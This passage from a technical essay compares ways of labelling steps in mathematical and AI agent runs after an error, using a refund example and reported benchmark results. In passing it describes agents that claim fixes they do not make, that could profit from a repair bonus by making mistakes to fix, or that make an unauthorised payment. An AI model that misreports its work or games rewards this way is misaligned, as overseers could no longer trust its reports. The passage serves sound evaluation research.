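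Graders avoid this by checking a step against the particular lines it uses and the rule it applies, instead of against everything that follows from the whole page. On that test, the sum of 2,500 passes and 2,600 fails. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a program that does something similar for artificial word problems. It checks whether a solution uses the right quantities and links them in the right way, and separately whether the calculations are also correct. In one of their tests, a small model took the right path in 41.3% of its solutions, but only 35.9% also had all the values right. The program could therefore recognise a sound route in the roughly 5% of solutions that contained a wrong calculation. (The path check is lenient, since it ignores whether the solver adds or multiplies.)

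Even in its strong form, the argument is much weaker for an agent that has misread an order number. "The customer's order is 4471" is false, but it could easily have been true. If it were, the customer would have bought a toaster for 40 euros and would want the money back, so the right draft would be a refund of 40 euros, not 400. Checking the draft against the agent's belief therefore shows a developer whether the agent would have prepared the correct refund if it had opened the correct order.

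The strong form can apply again if the overseer treats everything in the record as a premise, because the customer's message about a kettle contradicts the belief that the toaster order is the right one. Choosing which parts of the record the draft rests on takes work, but the draft's correctness is still defined.

### What the rule gains and what it discards

First-error labelling is attractive mainly because people can agree on the answer. When two of Uesato and colleagues' annotators labelled the same solution, they agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers had already used the same solutions to remove four of their 21 annotators for disagreeing too often. The task was harder when the final answer was right. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution contained any mistake, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34.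 Uesato and colleagues suggest that a failed solution often has one clear mistake, while the mistakes in a successful one are more subtle. The refund that ends well belongs to this harder group, although its mistake is easy to spot.

The labels also take little work to collect. Each annotator made one decision per solution, and 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels, or about six per decision. Uesato and colleagues at first also asked annotators for a corrected version of the wrong step, but found it difficult to explain precisely what they wanted.

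The rule loses little useful information when the task is to choose the best of many finished mathematics solutions. A solution with an error should usually be rejected, and the quality of its remaining lines rarely matters. The rule loses more when the overseer has to guide a run that already contains an error. Suppose the agent has opened order 4471 by mistake, and a PRM trained on prefix labels compares possible next steps. Every candidate belongs to a run that contains an error, so the correct label for each is "incorrect". The labels therefore don't train the PRM to score opening order 4417 above submitting the wrong refund.

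Agent runs also tend to be longer than mathematics solutions and to contain several mistakes, and a first-error label records only the earliest one. In Qi and colleagues' airline run, an overseer who stopped labelling at the mistake in step 9 would leave 40 steps unlabelled, including the decisive error at step 25.

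## Judging later steps by the premises they were given

An overseer labeling the steps after an error needs a standard that a step can meet even when something earlier is wrong. One such standard is *conditional correctness*. A step meets it by following from the premises it was given, whether or not they are true, so the 40-euro draft passes.

### From premises to labels

Mukherjee and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for mathematics in February 2025. They link each step of a solution to its premises and call the result a *premise-augmented reasoning chain* (PARC). The premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$, the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to check it, meet two conditions:

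$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \qquad\qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

Here $F$ is 1 if a reader could check the step from those earlier steps alone, and 0 if not.

Each step then gets one of three labels:

- **Correct:** the step contains no error, and all its premises are correct too.
- **Native error:** the step itself contains a miscalculation or doesn't follow from its premises.
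- **Inherited error:** the step is valid, but at least one of its premises is incorrect. (Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error.)

First, a language model lists the premises of each step. Next, the model checks the step's mathematics without seeing the rest of the solution, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. A step that fails either check is a native error. Finally, a program traces each step that passed both checks back through its premises, and marks it as an inherited error if any of them is wrong. Because a correct step needs correct premises, a later step that passed both checks but uses an inherited error is also marked as an inherited error.

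In the class-average problem, the total of 2,500 is an inherited error and the total of 2,600 is a native one.

The first five steps of the refund come out as follows, with the customer's message in the place of the mathematics problem:

| Step | Premises | Does it follow? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | The message | Yes | Correct |
| 2. Opens order 4471 | The message, step 1 | No, the message gives 4417 | Native error |
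| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | Step 2 | Yes | Inherited error |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | Step 1 | Yes | Correct |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | Steps 2 and 3 | Yes | Inherited error |

A developer who reads this table can see that the agent made one mistake, that two later steps depend on it, and that the refund method is safe to reuse.

Step 6 is more awkward to judge. The agent compares the draft with the complaint, sees the mismatch and opens the right order. Checking that comparison requires looking at the draft, so the draft is a premise under the definition, and it is incorrect. An overseer who followed the procedure exactly would therefore classify both step 6 and the 60-euro refund that depends on it as inherited errors.

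That can't be right, because step 6 doesn't depend on the draft being correct. It depends only on the draft naming a toaster, which it does. An overseer can avoid the problem by linking a step to an earlier one only when the step depends on the earlier one's content being true.

The definition also assumes that each step has a single set of premises. Suppose the agent had opened the right order and then looked up the kettle's price in two places, the order page and a catalogue, and both showed 60 euros. Either source is enough to check the amount in the draft, so there are two minimal sets of premises. If the catalogue entry was for a different kettle, the draft would be correct under one set and an inherited error under the other. The overseer would then have to find out which source the agent used, and the record may not show it.

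### How well language models apply the procedure

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the procedure on a dataset they built, PERL. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote solutions to problems from four collections. From each collection they took 50 solutions with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into the right solutions and carry the effects through the later lines. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with its premise labels in four and its error labels in five.

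For finding premises, *recall* is the share of the true premises that a model lists, and *precision* is the share of its listed premises that are true. Both are percentages here:

| Model | Recall, school problems | Precision, school problems | Recall, competition problems | Precision, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 81.3 | 96.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
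| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.4 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

The larger models miss few premises, and Mukherjee and colleagues regard recall as the measure that matters, because a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify, while an extra one doesn't affect the check. That holds for the second stage, but in the third an extra premise can cause a step to be mislabeled. If a model wrongly lists the order page as a premise of the refund-method lookup, the lookup is labeled an inherited error. On competition problems, about three in ten of the premises the larger models listed were not in the reference set, so such false labels could be fairly common.

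Asking the model about each pair of steps separately didn't solve this. On school problems with right answers, GPT-4o's recall rose from 93.7% to 99.0%, but its precision fell from 89.4% to 75.3%, partly because it listed steps that mattered only indirectly. This is a particular problem after a repair. The final 60-euro refund depends on the bad draft only through the comparison that exposed the error. If the model linked the refund directly to the draft, the refund would be judged as if the error had never been repaired. The method also takes many queries, since a 20-step run contains 190 pairs.

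Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking each step against its premises raised labelling accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, compared with a model that saw the whole solution up to the current step and chose a label directly. Some individual results fell outside that range, with Qwen 2.5 72B gaining 17 points on school problems and Llama 3.1 8B losing 5 on competition problems.

Most of the benefit is on exactly the steps that first-error labelling leaves out. The next table gives the percentage of steps labelled correctly in school-level solutions with wrong answers:

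| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

Even with the procedure, GPT-4o missed more than half of the inherited errors. Better premises don't seem to help, since both models did slightly worse on inherited errors when Mukherjee and colleagues gave them the reference premises. The more likely problem is that the model misses the original mistake. If it judges the step that opens order 4471 to be correct, the program finds no earlier error and marks the policy check and the draft as correct.

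The procedure also raises more false alarms. On correctly answered competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. These models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better with or without the procedure, but it is harder to guess whether the gap remains.

### The same step under other conventions

Several later projects also label steps after an error, but they draw the line in different places.

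*AudioProcessBench*, from June 2026, is stricter than conditional correctness about steps that use an error. As in the dog's bark example, a step may restate the error but may not build on it. Annotators also count a step as correct if it retracts, contradicts or abandons the error. The difficult step in the refund example, opening order 4417, therefore counts as correct because it abandons the earlier mistake.

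It can be hard to tell whether an agent is restating an error or using it during a run. If the agent copies the mistaken "40 euros" into its notes, it has only restated the error until a later step acts on those notes.

The written instructions for *AudioProcessBench* apply a similar test to the original mistake. A false claim counts as an error only if a later step or the final answer relies on it. For example, a false claim that a dog barked is labeled "correct" if nothing later relies on it. This rule is reasonable for explaining a wrong answer, but it makes a step's label depend on what happens afterward. For an agent that acts in the world, it could excuse a reckless action that happened to do no harm.

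*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, October 2026) is more lenient. It trains a PRM to find errors in written laboratory procedures before anyone carries them out, so the judge has no results to use. The paper also tests general-purpose language models on the task, with instructions not to fail an otherwise valid step merely because another step is wrong. In one example, the second of five steps for polishing a draft genome should align sequencing reads with the draft, but an altered version aligns the draft with itself. The reference labels mark only that step as wrong, although the next step is supposed to produce the polished genome.

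As an exception to the instruction, a step can still fail if it violates a concrete prerequisite. The scope of this exception is debatable, since one could say that producing a polished genome requires a usable alignment, just as drafting a refund requires the right order. The trained model was also worse at identifying unmet procedural dependencies (F1 score of 60.0) than inappropriate operations (84.6).

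For the refund, the three conventions would probably give these labels:

| Step | Mukherjee and colleagues | *AudioProcessBench* | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the order total is 40 euros | Inherited error | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | Inherited error | Wrong | Correct |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | Inherited error | Wrong | Correct, unless having the right order open is a prerequisite |
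| 6. Notices the mismatch and opens order 4417 | Inherited error, if taken literally | Correct | Correct |

Much of this disagreement disappears if the overseer keeps three labels. Anyone using the labels can then count inherited errors as correct or as wrong, depending on how strict they want the verdicts to be. Labels that only say "right" or "wrong" can't be converted into these three later, because they don't show whether a wrong step came from bad reasoning or bad information.

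Another option is to score different faults separately. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that first predicts whether a step's mathematics is sound and whether the step is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A second pass combines these predictions into one score. The draft refund would pass on calculation but probably fail on consistency, because it conflicts with the customer's message. From those two results, a developer would know not to look for an arithmetic mistake.

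Merging the two kinds of fault lowered the PRM's average F1 score on Zheng and colleagues' mathematics solutions from 69.5 to 67.0. This is modest evidence for keeping the two separate, but it doesn't show that the PRM judges steps after an error well. The PRM is tested only on finding the first error, and most of its training data came from Lightman and colleagues' labels, which usually stop there.

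A false premise can also lead to a true conclusion. If the toaster had also cost 60 euros, the draft would have been for the right amount but on the wrong order. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's answers to legal questions by whether the conclusion is right and by what is wrong with the premises, so "right conclusion from false premises" is its own category. The draft would be an inherited error under Mukherjee and colleagues' labels whatever the toaster cost, so an overseer who also wants to know whether the amount was right has to record that separately.

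### How examiners mark work after an error

Mathematics examiners have long had the same problem. They use *follow-through* marking, also called "error carried forward", in which a student can earn marks for correct work based on a wrong earlier result. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), the mark scheme for a national school examination, requires examiners to mark all the work after an error.

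*Notes and guidance* (2024), which the English examination board AQA wrote for teachers, has a three-mark example in which a student has to find one matrix and then multiply it by another. One student gets the first matrix wrong but multiplies it correctly, and earns two marks. Another gets the first matrix wrong and also makes a slip in the multiplication, and earns one. The examiner has in effect distinguished an error carried over from the first step from a new one. Neither student can get full marks, because follow-through doesn't restore the mark lost for the original mistake.

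Examiners also separate method from accuracy. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019), a specimen exam with its mark scheme, gives method marks for attempting a correct method and accuracy marks for the right values. A later mark scheme for the same qualification, *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ1 HL markscheme* (2021), gives no accuracy marks for work that uses an error from the same part of a question, but still allows method marks. On this basis, checking the refund policy would earn a method mark but no accuracy mark.

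Some of the limits on follow-through also suit agents well. The most useful one applies to errors that make the task easier. Qualifications Scotland gives follow-through marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as it should have been. In its example, a student has to solve $x^2 + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4$, drops the square when rearranging, and writes $x - 4x + 3 = 0$. The student correctly solves this to get $x = 1$ but still loses the mark, because solving a linear equation is no evidence of being able to solve a quadratic. A student who writes the same faulty line but then factorises the intended quadratic gets the mark.

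Suppose the shop required a manager's approval for refunds above 50 euros. The agent would have avoided that requirement by opening the toaster's order, so its flawless handling of a 40-euro refund wouldn't show whether it can obtain approval. An overseer could label the policy check as valid but too easy to earn credit. Similarly, *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), from Qualifications Scotland's predecessor, SQA, uses one symbol for correct work that earns follow-through credit and another for correct work that an error has made easier.

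Examiners disagree more about absurd results. In one question on the 2026 Scottish paper, a student who misuses Pythagoras' theorem can arrive at

$$\sin q = \frac{\sqrt{194}}{13} \approx 1.07$$

which is impossible, since a sine can't exceed 1. Qualifications Scotland tells examiners not to penalise this and to give follow-through marks for putting the value into the next formula. An older International Baccalaureate scheme, *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* (2011), instead withholds marks when an error leads to an inappropriate value, and gives $\sin\theta = 1.5$ as its example.

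Both policies are defensible. The student has already lost a mark for misusing the theorem, and the next mark is for a different skill. But a sine above 1 clearly indicates a mistake, and a careful student would go back and look for it. An agent that finds a toaster where it expected a kettle has a similar reason to check its earlier steps.

In "show that" questions, which state the result the student has to reach, Qualifications Scotland normally doesn't give the last mark by follow-through. An overseer might treat an agent's final, irreversible action the same way. The refund has to match the real order, so submitting 40 euros shouldn't get credit just because it follows from the draft.

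### Polished work on a false basis

Examiners can be generous in giving credit for valid steps that follow a mistake, because a wrong answer on paper harms nobody and the number of marks is fixed. An agent, however, can add any number of valid steps after a mistake.

In the version of the refund that ends with the wrong payment, five of the six steps follow from their premises. Another agent also opens order 4471, but then stops and asks the customer to confirm the item, and two of its three steps follow from their premises. If the overseer scored runs by the share of valid steps, the agent that paid the wrong amount would score 83% and the agent that asked would score 67%. Twenty more valid steps before the payment would raise the worse agent's score to 96%.

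Averaging the labels is misleading even though each one is accurate. Conditional correctness is useful for finding where the agent's reasoning broke down and for sparing valid later steps from penalties in training, but it doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. An overseer should therefore count native and inherited errors separately. One native error followed by twenty inherited errors means that the agent reasoned well after a single mistake but left that mistake uncorrected for a long time.

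### When the agent should have noticed

A more basic weakness of conditional correctness is that it leaves out evidence the agent ignored, because a step's premises are only the earlier steps it uses. The draft refund therefore passes despite the customer's message about a kettle.

In the PARC procedure, Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately hide everything except a step and its premises from the model that checks the step, because irrelevant material distracts it. Their results suggest that this works, but it also hides contrary evidence. An overseer can keep this narrow check for validity and separately check whether the agent should have caught the error by then.

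The separate check depends mainly on what the agent had seen by that step, and on how cheaply it could have confirmed what it believed. The possible damage matters too. Let $p_t$ be the probability that something is wrong, judged only from the record before step $t$. Let $L_t$ be the loss that the agent would avoid by finding the error now, and $c_t$ the cost of looking. The agent should have checked if

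$$p_t \, L_t > c_t$$

Suppose one order in a hundred is the wrong one even when nothing looks unusual, and fixing a wrong refund costs the shop 15 euros. A check before submitting is therefore worth up to 15 cents. Rereading the order page costs much less than that, but telephoning the customer costs more. Once a toaster appears on the page, $p_t$ is close to 1 and even a telephone call may be worthwhile.

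These numbers are invented, and an overseer will rarely have real ones. The comparison still sorts most cases:

| What the agent had seen | Cheapest useful check | Should it have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| The message names a kettle and order 4417; the page shows a toaster and order 4471 | Compare two texts already in the record | Yes, before relying on the page |
| The page shows the order number and price but no item | Compare two numbers | Yes, though swapped digits are easy to miss |
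| The customer mistyped the number as 4471; the page shows a toaster | Compare the item with the complaint, then ask | Yes, although opening the order was right |
| The customer mistyped the number; the page shows another kettle from the same account | Ask the customer which kettle broke | Perhaps, before a payment that nobody can reverse |
| The shop's own records give the wrong price for the kettle | Ask the accounts department | No |

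If the answer is yes, the overseer still has to decide where to record the failure. Marking every step until the agent notices would count one omission many times and blame the refund-method lookup, which was fine. A simpler rule is to label the first step that relies on the unconfirmed fact a "missed check", and to add another label only when the stakes rise. In the refund, the policy check at step 3 gets the first label. The lookup and the draft get none, because the agent can easily undo any changes they make. Submitting the 40 euros gets a second label, because it moves money. Without using the outcome, the rule therefore gives two missed checks to the agent that pays the wrong amount and one to the agent that compares the draft with the complaint.

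An overseer who already knows about the error can't easily judge how obvious it was. A fairer test is to show the run up to that step to a judge of similar ability to the agent, without mentioning the error, and ask whether anything in it conflicts. If the judge spots the conflict, the agent had a reasonable chance to spot it too. A judge's failure to find one is weaker evidence in the agent's favour, because the judge can overlook a plain contradiction just as the agent can.

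## Recognising and crediting recovery

At step 6 of the successful refund, the agent sees that its draft names a toaster and opens the kettle's order instead. The prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use can't show this correction, because they never switch back after an error. Other rules count the steps that build on an error as wrong too, but only until the agent corrects it.

### How an error spreads and stops

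Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wrote two such rules for language models that produce long mathematical solutions and often revise them midway:

- **Error propagation:** a step after an error is also wrong if it builds on the error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step after an error is correct if it fixes the error or introduces a new approach that is free of errors.

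One example problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides Briana's numbers the wrong way round and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6, so at step 6 it ranks Carla second. At step 7 it writes "Wait a minute" but repeats the same speeds. At step 8 it writes that it will recheck, divides the wrong way round again, and writes that the calculations are correct. It finds the mistake only at step 9 and then puts Briana second.

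Steps 5 to 8 count as wrong, and steps 9 to 11 as correct. A judge that looked for phrases such as "wait" or "let's recheck" would have credited two steps that changed nothing.

The two rules are less clear about a step that neither uses the error nor repairs it, such as looking up the customer's refund method. The propagation rule covers only steps that build on the error, so it should not apply to the lookup. But Yang and colleagues instructed their labelling model to mark a later step as wrong unless it makes a correction or brings in a new idea. A model that followed this literally would mark the lookup as wrong.

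### Judges and self-corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, while in the other each solution contained a mistake that the model later fixed. They then trained their own PRM on 1.7 million examples labelled under the two rules, and compared all four PRMs on individual steps. The table gives precision and recall for recognising correct steps, and all figures are percentages.

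| Judge | Accuracy, error-free solutions | Accuracy, self-corrected solutions | Step precision | Step recall | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 76.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 | 86.3 | 37.6 | 52.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 | 93.6 | 35.1 | 51.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | – | – | 85.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

All three existing judges did worse on self-corrected solutions. They may be working as intended, since a judge that treats any error as fatal should reject such a solution. But such a judge would also reject good work from a model that routinely checks itself.

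The Qwen judge's 88% may also overstate how well it recognises repairs. Its low precision shows that it often calls wrong steps correct, so it may accept many self-corrected solutions because it overlooks the mistake.

The new PRM was also better at choosing among 64 candidate solutions to a problem. It picked a correct solution for 81.6% of the problems in a standard competition set, against 77.8% for the next best judge. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, it tied with Math-Shepherd at 26.7%. However, the new PRM had an advantage over the other judges because it had trained on the same kind of long, self-correcting solutions that the test used.

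A fairer comparison keeps the solutions the same and discards every label after the first error. The PRM trained on those shorter records chose correctly for 78.0% of the first set of problems, compared with 79.2% for one trained on all the labels. When Yang and colleagues added solutions until both PRMs had the same number of labels, the gap disappeared. Labels on later steps therefore seem useful mainly because they extract more training data from each solution. (On AIME 2024 the full labels kept a small lead, but it amounted to two problems.)

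The method also depends on a capable labeller. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the step labels from OpenAI's o1, but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

### A score that can rise again

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built recovery into the judge's arithmetic. They treat a prefix as valid if the reasoning that the solver currently maintains has no unresolved error. For each step $t$, the judge estimates the chance $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid state and the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability $p_t$ that the state is valid after step $t$ is then

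$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t \qquad\qquad p_0 = 1$$

An invalid prefix can therefore become valid again. If $\beta_t$ is zero at every step, the formula reduces to the product used by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, which can never increase.

Suppose the judge puts the chance of a break at 0.05 for opening the account and 0.90 for opening order 4471. After step 2, the probability of a valid state is 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. Suppose steps 3 to 5 don't change it. If the judge gives step 6 a 0.90 chance of repairing an invalid state and a 0.02 chance of breaking a valid one, the probability rises to

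$$0.095 \times 0.98 + 0.905 \times 0.90 \approx 0.91$$

Without the repair term it would stay at about 0.09. As with other prefix labels, the low score at step 4 doesn't mean that the refund-method lookup was wrong.

The judge's weak point is its training data on repairs. Its human step labels come from Lightman and colleagues' collection, where most labelling stops at the first error, so it learns about repairs largely from final answers. If a solution seems to go wrong but ends with the right answer, training raises the judge's repair estimates for the steps in between. This would happen even if the solution reached the right answer by luck. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by using answers that a language model had already filtered for quality.

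Setting the repair chance to zero lowered performance in all four tests. The largest drop, from 72.2% to 68.9%, came when the judge guided a search by choosing which partial solutions to continue. One would expect repair to matter most there, because some of those partial solutions already contain errors.

### The rule for agents that use tools

Fan and colleagues adapted error propagation to agents, using their labels of +1, 0 and −1. A mistake gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a new subtask that doesn't depend on it. The correcting step itself earns +1. (Whether a repair should also earn a bonus in training is a separate question, since an agent could then profit from making mistakes to fix.)

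The successful refund comes out as follows:

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | + | Correct and useful |
| 2. Opens order 4471 | − | The original mistake |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | − | Uses the toaster's price |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | + | Doesn't depend on the order |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | − | Uses the toaster's order and price |
| 6. Notices the mismatch and opens order 4417 | + | Corrects the mistake |
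| 7. Refunds 60 euros | + | Uses the right order |

The word "until" can be misread here. Step 4 doesn't depend on the mistake, but it doesn't remove it either, and step 5 uses it again. An annotator who thought the error ended at the first independent step might give the draft a +. It is safer to check whether each step relies on anything that is still wrong.

Fan and colleagues' written instructions for model judges are slightly more lenient than the rule in their paper. Under the instructions, the −1 labels can stop once a step no longer depends on the wrong assumption and resumes progress, even if the agent hasn't acknowledged its mistake. An agent that opened the right order without mentioning its mistake would therefore get the same + as one that explained it.

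Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of 8,509 steps, a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. They could consult labels from three language models, which might have made them agree more often, so a separate group relabelled 100 runs without that help and matched the final labels on 84.06% of steps. Both agreement rates cover all steps, including the many before any mistake, so they don't show how well people agree on when an agent recovers.

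Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rule helps a model judge choose the best of eight attempts at a research question. Removing the rule cut the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. But it raised the rate from 49.1% to 52.8% with the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that doesn't reason at length first. This may be because a judge that places the error wrongly will also spread it to the wrong steps. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the changes are only seven, three and two questions.

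### What to demand before calling it a recovery

All these rules depend on deciding whether the agent has corrected its mistake. An agent's own statement that it has done so is poor evidence. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models from 129 saved points, each just after an agent had made a real mistake, and gave them different amounts of help. Full recovery was rare. On customer-service tasks, when gpt-oss-20b was given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, it told the user about the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none.

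For each error, Duan and colleagues' annotators specify an observable state that would show that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. They date the recovery to the first step where that state appears in the record, rather than relying on what the agent says. For the refund, the criterion could be that the agent has an order page open that shows the kettle and the number 4417. A statement like "I should double-check the order number" wouldn't meet it.

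The correction also has to be sound. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) requires a model reviewing its own work to judge the earlier step truthfully, without inventing an error in a correct step, and then to propose a valid correction or a specific next step. *Sentry* (2026), a system that intervenes when an agent fails, has a verifier that rejects repairs that introduce unsupported assumptions. If the refund agent closed the toaster's order and correctly guessed that the kettle cost 60 euros, the verifier should still reject the repair.

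An agent's beliefs may be easier to correct than its effects on the world. *Revisable by Design* separates the two. A developer can always restore the agent's earlier beliefs by cutting the record short, but can restore the world only if the action can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback. In the refund example, these would mean replacing "40 euros" in the agent's notes, cancelling the half-finished refund, and getting back money that has already left the shop. The survey found the last kind to be the rarest, although it matters most.

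An agent can complete its task without repairing the effects of an error. In Dokme and colleagues' tests on simulated personal apps, 84 runs passed the original task check, but 40 of them left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

A repair can also undo too much. *EvoUndo* (2026), which studies agents that modify their own supporting software, tested whether a system could undo one bad change and keep a later good one. Restoring a complete earlier copy failed in all 300 tests because it erased both changes. Suppose the refund agent had also updated the customer's address after opening the wrong order. Resetting everything to step 1 would remove the draft but also lose the new address.

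The agent then has to redo any work it based on the error, and by this standard even the successful refund has a flaw. At step 3 the agent checked the policy for a 40-euro refund, but it never checked it for 60 euros. The + on step 7 is fair only if the same policy covers both amounts. If refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval, the agent has corrected the order and then made an unauthorised payment.

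Undoing an action can create a similar problem in the agent's notes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that statements in the notes may become out of date once the environment returns to an earlier state. If the agent deletes its draft of a refund but its notes still list the refund as ready to submit, it may try to submit a draft that no longer exists.

Finally, the correction has to last. When Dokme and colleagues gave agents repair guidance on scripted tool-use tasks, the agents corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. An overseer should therefore check again at the end of the run. Duan and colleagues record a relapse as a new error, which seems right because the agent did recover before making another mistake. But several failed attempts before the first real correction all belong to the same error.

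For tasks that involve a user, Dokme and colleagues also require the agent to disclose the error, though it may do so after fixing it. They acknowledge that this is their own standard and not part of the original task policies. The requirement makes sense for a payment that the customer can see on a bank statement, but it seems excessive for a draft that the agent deleted before anyone saw it.

### Partial, lucky and late recoveries

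A single "recovered" label doesn't show which of these demands the agent met. The next table applies them to several ways the refund could continue after the 40-euro draft. We assume that one policy covers both amounts and, in the last three rows, that the shop can reverse a payment.

| What the agent does next | Error gone? | Effects repaired? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the order may be wrong, then submits 40 euros | No | No | No recovery |
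| Opens order 4417 but refunds the 40 euros from its draft | Only the order is right | No, the customer is still owed 20 euros | Partial |
| Opens order 4417 and refunds 60 euros | Yes | Yes, by replacing the draft | Full |
| Submits 40 euros for the toaster, then sends the missing 20 | The total is right | No, the toaster's record shows a refund | Partial |
| Submits 40 euros, reverses it, refunds 60 for the kettle and tells the customer | Yes | Yes, apart from the delay and any fees | Full, but late |
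| Submits 40 euros, reverses it and stops | Yes | Yes | Error corrected, task unfinished |

The pattern in the last row occurs in practice. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors in the customer-service tasks, but it left the user's goal unmet in all ten runs. Dokme and colleagues have a separate category, "correction only", for runs in which the agent repairs the error and then either admits that work remains or hands the user to a person. The step that reverses the error can still be labelled + because it repairs something, even though the run as a whole fails.

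Agents sometimes recover without understanding what went wrong. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after establishing that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. It eventually picks the right product without remarking on the loop. They count this as a recovery because the obstacle is gone. Suppose the shop's system rejects the toaster refund because the toaster order is too old, and the refund agent starts again and happens to open order 4417. The new step deserves a +, since opening that order is correct whatever prompted it. But it isn't evidence that the agent can catch its own mistakes, so an overseer who wants to measure that ability should record separately whether the agent identified the error.

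In the second ending, the agent submits the 40 euros and the run stops, so the labels are + − − + − −. There are no later steps that could earn credit for recovery. If the run had continued, the overseer would first need to know whether anyone could reverse the payment.

Dokme and colleagues checked whether each error could be fixed before testing any model. Of their 129 errors, they fixed 57 themselves, proved from the environment's code that 15 had no fix, and couldn't tell for the other 57. In a closer analysis of 30 runs, they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible in nine, and in all nine it was when the agent took the wrong action. An agent that has just made an irreversible payment shouldn't lose marks for failing to reverse it. It can still report the mistake and limit the harm, and an overseer can credit that as honest reporting without calling it recovery.

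### Whether a correction clears the original step

Yang and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, keep the original mistake marked as wrong after the agent repairs it. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite for mathematics. A language model first condenses long reasoning into a short solution, leaving out abandoned attempts and assumptions that the solver later overturned. A verifier then looks for the first wrong step in that solution. It is also told to count a step as correct if the solver later revises it accurately, and to consider only the last revision if there are several.

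Under this convention, the successful refund would shrink to four steps, none of them an error: open the account, look up the refund method, open order 4417, and refund 60 euros.

This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether the solver ended up with a sound argument. Some of the steps that go unpenalised were also never really mistakes. For example, a solver who squares both sides of an equation may get an extra root and discard it later, which is normal practice. But the condensed version can introduce new faults. Wu and colleagues had experts check 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged, using the summaries that came with the solutions. Six were correct, and in two of those the summary had left a gap in the logic.

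The convention is riskier for agents, because a summary can omit a false line from a proof but can't undo a payment. If the agent had submitted 40 euros and then reversed it, a summary that listed only the final refund would omit two transactions that the customer saw.

Marking the original step correct after a later repair is also a problem for a judge that has to score steps as they happen. The two refunds are identical up to step 5. If the repair made step 2 correct in one of them, the same record would have opposite labels, and the judge would have no way to tell which one applied. Wu and colleagues' verifier doesn't have this problem because it reads only finished solutions.

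*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats credit of this kind as an error in the training data. Its labels depend on whether a model can reach the right answer from a given step. Some continuations succeed only because they revise that step, so a second model looks for these and removes them from the count of successes. Opening order 4471 would then get no credit from a continuation that later switched to order 4417.

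For agents, the better default is to keep the − label on step 2 and record that step 6 repaired the error. People checking only whether the final refund is sound can then skip the repaired steps, and those steps can still be used as examples of mistakes when training a judge.

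## Measuring how each later step changed the chance of success

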